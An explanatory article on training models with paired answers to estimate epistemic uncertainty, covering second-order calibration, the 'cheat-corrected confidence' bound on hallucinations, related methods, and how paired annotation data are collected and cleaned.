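Two tosses of each coin are enough to distinguish the collections that single tosses could not. Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, and the first toss of an unknown coin is a head. The odds are now nine to one that this coin favours heads, so the chance of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for unrelated tosses. The difference is 0.16, or 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5). Its square root is 0.4, which matches the gap between each coin's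 actual chance of heads and the model's 50%.

For coins that the model knows to be fair, a first head changes nothing. The second prediction stays at 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. The coins with two heads or two tails, which explained Barber's impossibility result, are at the other extreme:

| Coins | Chance of heads | Chance of heads after one head | Variance | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
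| All fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A developer needs the second toss only for training. Afterwards, the model can output both the 50% and the typical gap for a coin nobody has tossed.

The calculation requires the tosses to be independent. If someone recorded the first toss twice, fair coins would look like two-headed and two-tailed ones, and the calculation would indicate ignorance even though the model's probability was exactly right.

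### Why training on pairs rewards honest reports

The conversion also works in reverse. Adding p̂(y₁|x) × p̂(y₂|x) back to the covariance from a second-order calibrated model gives the average of p(y₁|X) × p(y₂|X), which is a calibrated prediction for pairs. Each second-order calibrated model thus corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair predictor. Any method that reports the variance correctly, Bayesian or not, implicitly contains good predictions of pairs, and a developer who wants the variance can get it by applying ordinary techniques for getting calibrated predictions to pairs.

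Johnson and colleagues use the usual cross-entropy loss, treating each pair of answers as a single outcome. They minimise the average of −log p̂(y₁, y₂|x) over questions with two answers each. The model's expected loss for a group is lowest when its probabilities match how often the pairs occur in that group.

Scoring pairs also avoids the obstacle that Bengs and colleagues found for single outcomes, because a forecaster who believes that all coins are fair and one who believes in the 90/10 mixture predict pairs differently. The first gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of 0.25. The second gives 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails and 0.09 to each mixed pair. If the coins are the 90/10 mixture, the first forecaster has an expected log loss of 1.386 and the second has 1.165. If they are fair, the first still has 1.386 and the second has 1.650. Each forecaster therefore expects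 the lowest loss when she reports what she believes.

A language model can write one answer and then the other, which gives the pair a probability of p̂(y₁|x) × p̂(y₂|y₁, x). Training then teaches it to copy information from the first answer into the second whenever the question alone doesn't supply it. Johnson and colleagues saw this in pairs of answers drawn from their pi model. For digit 2506, which the model had not learned, the second answer usually agreed with the first. For digit 236, which the model had learned is an eight, one first answer misstated the number of letters in "eight", and the second answer did not repeat the mistake.

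The theorem applies to a model that is calibrated over pairs, but training only pushes a model toward that calibration. An underfit model can still be calibrated this way. For example, a model that gives every coin in the mixture the same four probabilities (0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09) can't distinguish the coins, but it is perfectly calibrated over pairs and its reported variance is correct. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that calibration tends to emerge in models with enough capacity, and matching average frequencies is easier than learning every coin's bias. There are vastly more possible pairs of sentences than of coin flips, however, and the researchers acknowledge that calibrated predictions over all of them are inherently difficult.

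The comparison is also meaningful only if the model uses the same knowledge of the question to predict both answers. Calibrating the two predictions separately doesn't ensure this. For example, a model might give every coin a 50% chance of heads on the first toss but recognise the coin's type when it predicts the second. Both predictions are calibrated, but for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, the calculation gives 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2, and a variance can't be negative.

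### Earlier methods with a second label

The idea of using repeated labels to separate noise from ignorance is older than pair prediction. In *DEUP* (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, 2021), Lahlou and colleagues train one model to make predictions and another to predict the size of its errors on data outside the training set. They then subtract an estimate of the noise in the data, and the remainder is the epistemic uncertainty. If the noise is about the same everywhere, someone who only wants to rank inputs can skip the subtraction. Otherwise they need a noise estimate, which can come from a second label for the same input. For numerical labels, half the average squared difference between two such independent labels equals the variance of the noise.

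This gives the right result for the coins. Two tosses of a 90% or 10% coin differ 18% of the time, so with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the noise is half that, or 0.09. The model's squared error is 0.25, so the remainder is 0.16. For fair coins, the two tosses differ half the time, so the noise is 0.25 and the remainder is 0.

Pair prediction gets the same number without a separate error model, and it handles answers that can't be subtracted, such as sentences. Johnson and colleagues also point out that Lahlou and colleagues focus on regression, where the output is a number, and on what happens when the estimators become optimal. When the two estimators are less than optimal, an error in either one directly affects the difference.

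Narimatsu, Ozawa and Kumano (2023), in *Collision Probability Matching Loss for Disentangling Epistemic Uncertainty from Aleatoric Uncertainty*, took their second label from psychology, where researchers routinely ask a person to rate the same item twice and count how often the ratings agree. The expected rate of agreement is the sum of p² over the possible labels, p being the true probability of each. Writing q for the model's probabilities, its squared error is

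sum of (p − q)² = sum of p² − 2 × (sum of pq) + sum of q².

The first term is the rate of agreement. The sum of pq is the average probability that the model gave to the labels people chose, and the sum of q² depends only on the model. Narimatsu and colleagues add a penalty during training that reduces the difference between these two sums. When they are equal, the squared error is the rate of agreement minus the sum of q². For the 90/10 coins that is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, which is twice 0.16 because it counts the error for both heads and tails.

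In the experiment, 50 people rated 120 artificial faces on two five-point scales, one for how positive the emotion was (valence) and one for how intense it was (arousal). Each person rated a quarter of the faces twice. The two ratings agreed 61% of the time for valence and 50% for arousal. A small neural network trained with the penalty had a sum of q² of 0.47 for valence and 0.39 for arousal. Subtracting these from the agreement rates gives squared errors of 0.14 and 0.11. The network predicted arousal less accurately, but its probabilities were no further from the true ones than they were for valence. The lower accuracy more likely comes from people judging arousal less consistently.

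In a simulation where the true probabilities were known, the estimated error approached the real one as the number of faces grew.

That result helps in deciding whether a better model is worth building. It helps less in deciding when a model should abstain, because it is an average over the data and doesn't identify the faces the network gets wrong. Narimatsu and colleagues used the second ratings only to compute the rate of agreement. Johnson and colleagues train on the second answers, which lets their model assign a separate variance to each new question.

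*ZigZag* (2022), by Durasov and colleagues, seems at first to be the method most similar to pair prediction. Their network makes a prediction, receives that prediction as an extra input, and predicts again. They treat a large change between the two predictions as a sign of uncertainty. In training, the extra input is the correct label, and the network has to output that same label.

A network that receives the result of a coin toss and has to output that same result will learn to copy it, so its prediction moves from 50% to 100% for fair and biased coins alike. If it has to predict a separate second toss, copying is a bad strategy for fair coins, and the network has to learn how well the first toss predicts the second. Durasov and colleagues expect the copying to fail when an input, or its combination with a label, is unlike anything in the training data, much as a network trained to compress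 and restore familiar images does badly on unfamiliar ones. They present the resulting signal as covering both kinds of uncertainty with much less computation than an ensemble. Johnson and colleagues note that this method assumes the input determines the right output and relies on the network's built-in tendencies, whereas theirs relies on calibration.

### Two answers or two questions

Other researchers have studied joint predictions about different inputs. In two papers from 2021, Osband, Wen and colleagues argued that a model that represents its own uncertainty should be judged on how well it predicts the outcomes for a series of inputs together. Suppose a mint's coins all land heads 60% of the time, or all land heads 40% of the time, and nobody knows which. Heads from one coin then makes heads from the next more likely, and a model has to account for this to predict the series well. Joint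 prediction in this sense measures how quickly a model could learn from new data.

If you toss a hundred different coins from the 90/10 collection once each, the correct joint prediction is a hundred independent 50:50 tosses, the same as for fair coins, so these tosses don't measure what a second toss of the same coin measures.

Joint prediction needs a model that links its predictions for different inputs, whereas a pair predictor treats each question separately. Bayesian neural networks link predictions this way, and so does the epinet, which Osband and colleagues built. The epinet adds a random number or vector to a network's input. Each random draw gives a complete set of predictions, and the spread across draws represents uncertainty. Osband and colleagues use joint prediction mainly to evaluate models. They train on single answers, and their argument that this produces good joint predictions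 assumes that the data came from a distribution of known form. Johnson and colleagues' method doesn't need that assumption, but it requires collecting second answers.

### What more than two answers add

The variance only partly describes the spread of the true probabilities. Suppose 36% of the coins in a collection are fair, 32% have two heads and 32% have two tails. The chance of heads is 50% and the variance is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, as in the 90/10 collection, so pairs of tosses look the same in both. Yet a model that predicts 50% is off by 0.4 for every coin in the 90/10 collection, while here it is exactly right for the 36% that are fair and off by 0.5 for the rest. Three tosses per coin wouldn't reveal the difference either, because both collections are symmetric, but four tosses would. The probability of four heads in a row is 0.328 in the 90/10 collection and 0.343 in the other.

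*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) generalises the method to any number of answers. In its example, a model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. Two doctors looking at the same scan will disagree half the time if the scan is ambiguous, but they will always agree if the model is failing to distinguish clear cases that need a cast from clear cases that don't.

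Their ideal is a model that outputs a full mixture, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%". The model is higher-order calibrated if each mixture it predicts matches the true probabilities in the group. To approach this ideal, they collect k independent labels for each input, called a k-snapshot, and require the model's predictions of these snapshots to be calibrated. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the second-order calibration of Johnson and colleagues.

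For yes-or-no labels, a model calibrated on snapshots of size k gives the first k moments of the true probabilities in a group, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵏ. As k grows, these moments determine the whole mixture more closely. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the distance between the predicted and true mixtures is at most the calibration error plus (number of labels)/(2√k). The second term shrinks slowly. For coins it is 1/√k, so it takes a hundred tosses per coin to reduce it to 0.1.

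The number of answers Ahdritz and colleagues need to split a model's total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts depends on how they measure uncertainty. Two answers per input are enough with Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p), because its average over a group depends only on the averages of p and p². Shannon entropy, the measure that goes with log loss, depends on all the moments of p. Both coin collections above have an average Brier entropy of 0.36, but the average Shannon entropy is 0.325 for the 90/10 coins and 0.250 for the others. According to the theory, halving the error in an estimate of Shannon entropy requires about 2.6 times as many answers per input and much tighter calibration. When both measures are scaled to reach 1 for a fair coin, they never differ by more than 0.15, and Ahdritz and colleagues recommend Brier entropy for most practical purposes.

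Their experiments mostly use a method that leaves the original model unchanged. They train an ordinary image classifier, sort images into groups by the classifier's top label and confidence, and collect k labels for each image in a further set. The model's prediction for any image in a group is then the collection of label frequencies seen in that group. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles with at least 50 human labels each, using half the pictures to calibrate and half to test. They measured how far each group's estimated aleatoric uncertainty was from the true average.

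| Method | Error in aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 label per image | 0.501 |
| 2 labels | 0.307 |
| 5 labels | 0.158 |
| 10 labels | 0.088 |
| 50 labels | 0.026 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.308 |
| Epinet | 0.307 |

Two labels do no better than an ensemble trained on single labels here, but much of their error comes from the way the experiment estimates entropy. It computes the Shannon entropy of each image's k labels and averages the results. Two tosses of a fair coin, for example, match half the time, which gives an entropy of zero, so the average would be half the true value. The bias shrinks as k grows, and this alone would produce a steady improvement down the table. With Brier entropy, doubling the estimate from pairs removes the bias exactly. The experiment therefore shows that many labels give accurate estimates, but not how much information two labels contain.

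The size of the errors is also puzzling. Averaged over many images, this estimate can't exceed the true entropy, so an error of 0.307 should not be possible if the paper is right that the average image has an entropy of 0.17. The trend in the errors is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

The calibrated model picked out sensible examples. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly taken from odd angles or tightly cropped, but people recognise them easily, so a better model could learn to do the same. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, though one image of a cat in a person's arms looks clear enough and had still divided the annotators.

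Ahdritz and colleagues also compared this method, which regroups afterwards, with training directly on snapshots, as Johnson and colleagues do. They used FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces in which ten people labelled the emotion in each. With two labels per image, the error was 0.349 for regrouping and 0.418 for direct training. With four labels, it was 0.139 for regrouping and 0.355 for direct training. Direct training was slightly more accurate (82% against 80%). The two methods can sort the images into different groups, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap at four labels is large.

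Even ten labels per input left substantial error on the curve that Johnson and colleagues designed to be hard to fit. The distance between predicted and true mixtures was 0.40, compared with 0.96 for a naive prediction. The 0.40 fell to 0.21 when Ahdritz and colleagues left out the worst 5% of groups.

Collecting label frequencies group by group works only when there are few possible snapshots. Ten labels allow 55 pairs, ignoring order, but 2,002 snapshots of size five and 92,378 of size ten. The CIFAR-10H experiment had about 50 calibration images per group, far too few for the paper's guarantee to cover the larger snapshots. When the labels are sentences, nobody can list even the possible pairs, so a model has to learn from pairs of answers to some questions how to predict pairs for others. Direct training on pairs can do this, and it needs only one extra answer per training question.

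## Collecting paired answers

Pair prediction needs two answers to each training question. The answers must be independent given the question and follow the same response distribution. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting such pairs by asking two randomly chosen people.

It isn't always obvious what counts as part of the question. Suppose half of all hospitals treat a fracture with a cast and half with a splint, and every doctor follows the local custom. A developer shows each of many X-rays to two doctors. If she picks both at random from the whole country, they agree half the time, like two tosses of a fair coin, and a model that gives each treatment 50% has a variance of 0. If she picks both from the same hospital, using a different hospital for each X-ray, they always agree, and the same model has a variance of 0.25. The model doesn't know the hospital's custom, which now counts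 as something it could have known because both doctors share it.

Johnson and colleagues conclude more generally, in an appendix, that the question is whatever information makes the two answers independent and identically distributed. Knowledge that the answerers share counts as knowable, even if the developer never gives it to the model (as with the hidden hazard in the paper's navigation task). Anything that differs between the answerers at random counts as noise. Johnson and colleagues see this as a strength, because a developer can define the relevant knowledge by choosing whom to ask, without writing it down. But then nobody can interpret a high or low variance without knowing how the developer chose the answerers.

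### What copying does to the variance

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, but 10% of the second answers in its training data are copies of the first. After a head, the chance of a second head is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A calibrated pair predictor learns this, so the variance computed from its predictions is 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.025, when the true value is 0. The square root of 0.025 is about 0.16, so the model's correct 50% prediction appears to be off by about 16 percentage points. More data with the same share of copies would not fix this, because the copying is a real pattern in the pairs. This example and the other calculations below that use coins or made-up percentages are illustrations, not published results.

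Copying does more harm when there are many possible answers. Suppose people give a particular sentence with probability 0.001, and a model correctly predicts this. With 10% copying, seeing the sentence once raises its predicted probability about a hundredfold, to 0.101, though it should not change. With 1% copying, the probability still rises elevenfold. Long answers rarely match word for word by chance, so a developer can find verbatim copies, but a worker who paraphrases someone else's answer is much harder to catch.

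Cleaning the data can do similar damage. If a developer removes every pair in which two people disagree, the remaining pairs for a fair coin are all two heads or two tails, and the variance comes out at 0.25. Removing pairs that look too similar has the opposite effect. If a model hasn't learned a digit of pi, only pairs in which both people name the same digit can train it to flag that digit as unknown, so deleting those pairs hides what the model doesn't know.

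### Choosing who answers

Two random annotators satisfy the requirement if they work separately and come from a large pool. The model then imitates the pool. A small fixed panel is less suitable. Suppose one member of a panel of three always says yes and the other two always say no. Two different members never both say yes, so the calculation gives 1/3 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.11, but a variance cannot be negative. With a panel of 30 split evenly between yes and no, the error is less than 0.01.

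Annotators may also use a chatbot to do the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model to write a summary. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) later estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

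Crowd workers still submit answers written by language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed such answers. The most experienced researchers noticed them more often, which suggests that others had missed some.

Answers remain independent when workers use chatbots, provided that each worker decides alone whether to use one and gets a fresh reply. This is true even though chatbots' answers tend to resemble each other. The process being imitated becomes a mixture of people and chatbots, so a false answer that chatbots regularly give counts as correct imitation, as a popular myth does. Researchers who try to remove the chatbots' answers can introduce the bias described above. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed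 such answers, 32% took high similarity between workers as a sign of chatbot use, and 57% excluded answers they believed came from a language model.

Asking one person twice is convenient, but people remember their first answer, so the second is effectively a copy. Even without memory, the two answers share that person's opinions. The doctors in the hospital example would each repeat their own custom, and the model would flag that it doesn't know which doctor it is imitating. That result is sensible for a developer who wants to imitate a particular person and tells the model who is answering, but it overstates the model's ignorance for someone who wants to know what doctors in general would say.

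Sampling two answers from a stronger model is the cheapest option. Ahdritz and colleagues mention it for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and point out that the large model can supply any number of answers per question. The answers are independent if each comes from a separate conversation, but not if the model gives both in one reply, because the first then influences the second. But the small model learns only what the large one would say. If the large model has not learned digit 5641 of pi, the small model can match its guesses perfectly and report a variance of 0 without knowing the digit.

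A developer could also search the web for questions that several people have answered, but the answers may not be independent and the questions may not be the same. The second writer may have read the first, or both may have copied from the same page, which inflates the variance. Questions that look alike may also need different answers, such as "Who is the prime minister?" in 2019 and in 2024, which makes the variance too small. If 10% of second tosses in the 90/10 collection came from the wrong coin, the variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.144, and if all of them did, it would fall to 0. The two errors can cancel out, so a plausible variance is weak evidence that the pairs are sound. Velutharambath and colleagues also expect text written with AI to spread through web data.

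Johnson and colleagues compare deliberately choosing who answers to running a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance so that they need fewer assumptions about causes. Nobody chooses who answers in pairs taken from the web, and Johnson and colleagues warn that their technique may not apply if nobody controls how the answers are produced.

Some questions have no second answer. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen once per patient. A second doctor can give another opinion, but a model trained on opinions learns to predict what doctors expect rather than what happens to patients.

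### Datasets with several answers per item

Some published datasets contain several answers to each item. Many concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each item. Two workers reviewed each item in *WANLI* (2022). *PEDANTS* (2024) includes items for which two workers judged whether an answer to a factual question was as good as the reference answer.

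Paired answers in free text, which a language model would need, are rarer. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) uses photographs that four people each described in a sentence. These captions suit a model that takes images as input. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), volunteers wrote an assistant's replies to other volunteers' messages, often several to the same message.

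| Source | Answer | Answers per item | Size | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | one of two or three labels | 100 | 4,645 items | up to about $0.05 per label |
| *WANLI* | label | 2 | 118,724 items | not given |
| *PEDANTS* | judgement of an answer | 2 | 6,626 items | not given |
| *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* | caption | 4 | 10,000 items | not given |
| Kilcher and colleagues | free-text reply | varies | 69,614 replies | unpaid volunteers |

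The 464,500 labels in ChaosNLI took a month to collect and, at five cents each, cost at most about $23,000 in pay. Nie and colleagues wanted to measure the spread of opinion on each item. Pair prediction needs only two labels per item, so the same money would have covered 232,250 items.

More careful answers cost more. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) paid annotators $0.60 per item to label and explain their labels. *MSciNLI* (2024) paid computer science students $15 an hour for labelling. At that rate, if a free-text answer takes ten minutes, second answers to 10,000 questions cost $25,000. Johnson and colleagues think collecting pairs for fine-tuning (later training on a smaller dataset) may still be easier than methods that require changing a model's design, especially for large models, but they did not try it on a large language model.

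The table counts the workers' original answers. Training on pairs requires these, but projects often merge them before training. When two WANLI workers disagreed about an unedited item, the final dataset kept one of the two labels at random. PEDANTS resolved by hand the 801 disagreements among its double judgements, 12.1% of the total.

The two answers in a pair may also come from different processes. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), about a tenth of the items have five labels. One of these comes from the person who wrote the statement to fit that label, so only the other four, from people who read the finished statement, are comparable. In the OpenAssistant data, a few very active volunteers wrote much of the text. If different people wrote the two replies to a message, this imbalance mainly affects whom the model imitates. The guidelines forbade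 pasting text from ChatGPT, but Kilcher and colleagues accept that some volunteers may have automated their entries.

### Matching the answerers and being right

Even perfectly collected pairs measure only how well a model predicts what the answerers would say. If everyone in the pool believes that goldfish forget things after a few seconds, both answers will repeat the myth, and a model that has learned to predict these answers will give the myth a probability of 1 with a variance of 0.

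Guessing causes a different error. If nobody in the pool knows the answer to a yes-or-no question and everyone guesses at random, the pairs look like tosses of a fair coin. The model learns to give both answers as if both were valid, and half its answers are false. Nie and colleagues told workers who felt uncertain to pick the category they thought best, so their data don't distinguish guesses from considered judgements. This made sense for a study of opinion, but developers who want a model to flag such questions should let people answer "I don't know". The model can then learn to give that answer where people would.

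For questions with an answer that someone can look up, developers can reasonably meet this objection by asking people who know the subject. The imagined answerers in the pi example always looked the digit up, so any answer that matched theirs was right. Kilcher and colleagues similarly told volunteers to present only information from credible sources unless the request called for something else.

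But the variance doesn't show how accurate the experts are. If a crowd shares a false belief on 20% of questions and a panel of experts shares one on 1%, a model that matches the crowd perfectly is wrong 20% of the time, and one that matches the experts perfectly is wrong 1% of the time. The variance is 0 on every question for both models, so a developer can learn which is more accurate only by checking their answers against another source of truth.

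Projects often select experts for agreement, so their choice of experts also deserves some suspicion. *MSciNLI* trained seven students and kept the three who agreed most often with one of the authors. *Co-training for Low Resource Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained students until their labels agreed well enough with the authors', then kept only the items whose majority label matched an automatically assigned one. Nie and colleagues showed workers the majority's answer whenever they missed a test item on which at least 95% of earlier workers had agreed, and blocked those whose accuracy fell below 75%.

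These checks remove careless workers, and some check is necessary. The 2015 study had to delete random guesses from an early batch and then limited the work to about 30 trusted people. But selecting workers who agree with an author also favours people who share the author's mistakes, and paired answers can't reveal a mistake that both people make.

Selecting annotators does not remove all the disagreement either. The three students chosen for MSciNLI agreed with the author on 76–79% of items. The annotators in the co-training study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the remaining differences are reasonable. In an item from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, the text describes some wax models on display in a museum, and the statement is that thousands of people come to see them. About 73% of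 the labels were "neither", since the text gives no visitor numbers, but 23% were "follows", and one annotator explained that museums usually attract many people. Choosing annotators more strictly could remove the "follows" labels from the data without showing that they were wrong.

A better test would select experts by their accuracy on questions with independently established answers, such as digits of pi or diagnoses later confirmed by surgery. This would catch mistakes that the experts share with the person who hires them. Developers would still have to rely on the experts' judgement for questions that nobody has settled.

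## Scoring an answer and deciding whether to give it

Once a model has been trained on pairs, people no longer have to supply second answers. The model answers a new question, then a program shows it that answer as if an expert had given it and has the model score it again. Johnson and colleagues call this self-cheating.

Let p̂₁ be the model's probability for the answer given only the question, and p̂₂ its probability for the same answer after self-cheating. The cheat-corrected variance is

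V = p̂₁ × (p̂₂ − p̂₁),

and the cheat-corrected confidence is

C = p̂₁ ÷ p̂₂.

V is the variance that a calibrated pair predictor assigns to the answer, so it estimates the squared gap between p̂₁ and the true probability. C is 1 if seeing the first answer does not raise the model's predicted probability that the second answer will match it, and C approaches 0 as that increase grows.

To compute both, a program writes the question followed by two copies of the answer. It runs the model over this text once and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each copy separately. Subtracting the second total from the first and exponentiating gives C. The program doesn't need more samples or a way to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. Johnson and colleagues found that padding every answer to the same length in training helped. Without padding, the second answer starts at a different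 position each time, which makes it harder to predict than the first and adds noise to C.

For digit 5641 of pi, the two scores come out like this:

| Model | Answer | p̂₁ | p̂₂ | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not learned the digit | "That is 7" | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.1 |
| Has not learned the digit | "It's odd" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| Has learned the digit | one of ten ways to say "odd" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

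V is larger for "It's odd", even though that is the safer guess. C ranks the two guesses correctly because it compares the variance with the square of the probability: C = p̂₁² ÷ (p̂₁² + V). V is also uninformative for long answers because it can never exceed p̂₁, so a sentence with a probability of one in a million has a tiny V whether it is true or false. C is more useful for deciding whether to give an answer, while V suits someone who wants the probability itself, such as the share of doctors who would choose a cast.

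### Why 1 − C limits the share of false answers

Johnson and colleagues prove that among the answers a program gives,

share of statistical hallucinations ≤ 1 − (average C of those answers).

The proof uses only the mean and variance of the true probability. For one answer y and one group of inputs, let m be the average of p(y|X) over the group and s the average of its square, so the variance is s − m². For a calibrated pair predictor, p̂₁ is m and the probability that two people both give this answer is s, so p̂₂ = s/m and C = m²/s. Since an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, C cannot exceed 1.

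Now let h be the share of inputs in the group for which nobody would ever give this answer. These inputs add nothing to m, so over the remaining share, 1 − h, the true probability must average m/(1 − h). The average of its square over those inputs is then at least m²/(1 − h)². The other inputs add nothing to s either, so for the whole group

s ≥ (1 − h) × m²/(1 − h)² = m²/(1 − h).

Rearranging gives 1 − h ≥ m²/s = C, or h ≤ 1 − C. Averaging over all the groups and answers gives the theorem. (The published proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance falls far below its mean.)

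The theorem requires the model to be calibrated over pairs of answers, which training encourages but does not ensure. It also requires that the program use the question only through the model's outputs, both when it picks an answer and when it decides whether to respond. The usual ways of generating text meet this second condition, including sampling at a chosen temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's distribution, and beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once.

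The second condition is easy to break without noticing. For example, a search tool might read each question first, answer the easy ones itself and pass the rest to the model. The questions that reach the model may then be harder than others in the same group. "That is 7" still gets a C of 0.1, but more than 90% of such answers could be false, because the tool selected the questions using information the model does not have.

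### When the bound is exact and when it is too high

The proof loosens the bound in only one step, where it replaces an average of squares with the square of an average. The two are equal, and the bound is exact, if the answer's true probability is the same wherever it is not zero. For example, "That is 7" has a true probability of 0.5 for a tenth of the late digits and zero for the others, so C is 0.1 and exactly 90% of these answers are false.

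If the model is unsure only of style, the bound is too high. Suppose a model knows that the digit is 7 but cannot tell which of two forums a question comes from. People write "That is 7" 9% of the time in one forum and 1% of the time in the other, and each forum supplies half the questions in a group. Then p̂₁ is 0.05 and s is (0.0081 + 0.0001)/2 = 0.0041, which gives C = 0.0025/0.0041 = 0.61. The bound on false answers is therefore 39%, although none are false. Johnson and colleagues expect this to be common in realistic settings, where C would still measure the model's general uncertainty but would overstate the chance of a hallucination.

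Long answers make this worse. If a model's uncertainties about the sentences of an answer are unrelated, C for the whole answer is the product of the sentences' values. If ten sentences each have a C of 0.95, the whole answer has a C of about 0.60, even if the model is unsure only about wording.

The theorem also has a blind spot, because it counts only answers with a true probability of exactly zero. If one person in a hundred misreads the digit before answering, every digit has some small chance of appearing among the answers and nothing counts as a statistical hallucination. C hardly changes, though. With the misreadings spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, "That is 7" gets 0.102 instead of 0.1. Cantelli's inequality also covers this case, since for any cut-off t below p̂₁,

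share of inputs with a true probability of t or less ≤ V ÷ (V + (p̂₁ − t)²).

With t = 0.001, the formula gives at most 90.2% of the group, and the correct figure is 90%.

### Three rules for answering or declining

Johnson and colleagues propose three rules for using C to decide whether to give an answer. Each uses a threshold β, the largest value of 1 − C that the developer will accept. If the pair predictor is calibrated, each rule keeps the share of hallucinations among the answers given at or below β.

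The simplest rule is a filter, where the program generates one answer by any ordinary method and withholds it if 1 − C exceeds β. The program can also resample, drawing answers until one has 1 − C below β. The last rule considers all the answers that pass the threshold and gives the one the model rates most probable, or declines if none passes. The program can't list every possible answer, so in practice it has to search a large sample.

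These rules behave differently on a question the model can't answer. For the model that has not learned digit 5641, answers that name a digit have a C of 0.1 and answers that say odd or even have a C of 0.5. With β = 0.05, the filter and the search for the best answer always decline. Resampling never stops, so a developer would need to limit the number of attempts. With β = 0.6, resampling stops, but it only returns answers that say odd or even, and these are wrong half the time.

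The best β depends on what the developer wants to control. Suppose a calibrated model receives 1,000 questions about the digits of pi and has learned half of those digits. It draws one answer to each question, and a filter selects which answers to give. For the digits the model hasn't learned, half its answers are a specific digit and half are "odd" or "even".

| Largest 1 − C allowed | Answers given | Average 1 − C | False answers |
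|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1,000 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 0% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.5 guarantees that at most 50% of answers are false, but only 17% are, because most answers that pass score well above the minimum. The theorem bounds the average, so a developer with a target for the overall error rate can loosen the threshold until the average of 1 − C reaches it. This would allow many more answers than setting β equal to the target.

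That reasoning is wrong if each false answer carries its own penalty. Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The developer should then apply the threshold to each answer separately and set β to 1 − t. For t = 0.75, that means declining whenever C is below 0.75. Some declined answers would have been worth giving, because C can understate the chance that an answer is right.

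### The experiment with digits of pi

To test the method on text, Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million parameters, tiny by the standards of commercial language models, on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi". A set of hand-written rules generated two random true answers to each request. An answer could name the digit, say whether it was even or odd, spell it, or give the number of letters in its name, and most answers began with one of eight openings such as "That's" or "Sure, it is". One answer in a hundred was "Reply hazy, try again", whatever the digit. (The printed weights for the four kinds of statement add up to well over 1, so the exact proportions are uncertain.)

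Training ran for 50,000 steps with 1,024 requests each. Early digits came up far more often than late ones. The sampling formula implies that the model saw digit 236 about 9,000 times and digit 2506 about 24 times. It learned digit 236 but failed to learn digit 2506, even though the training data included it.

Johnson and colleagues then drew 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits, 360,000 in all, and checked them against the rules that had generated the training data. An answer counted as a hallucination if those rules could never have produced it for that digit. They sorted the answers into bins by C and counted the hallucinations in each bin. Where C was below 1, the hallucination rate was generally slightly lower than 1 − C, as the theorem predicts.

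They also compared C with other methods for deciding which answers to keep. Two used the answer's log-probability, either in total or averaged over its tokens. Another, answer clustering, counted how many sampled answers meant the same thing, using either 10 samples or all 120. For each method, they ranked the answers from most to least trustworthy and tracked the hallucination rate as they accepted more of them. Ranking by how close C was to 1 gave a hallucination rate similar to or lower than those of the other methods.

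Some of the published scores show why log-probability does worse. For the unlearned digit 2506, the guess "That's the number six" had a total log-probability of −4.649. For the learned digit 236, which is an eight, the true answer "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" had −4.846, so a ranking by total puts the guess first. Averaging over tokens can also rank a guess above a true answer. "That's spelled S E V E N", another guess about digit 2506, averages about −0.87 per token, because the last three letters are nearly certain once the model has written S and E. The true answer "That's eight" averages about −1.43.

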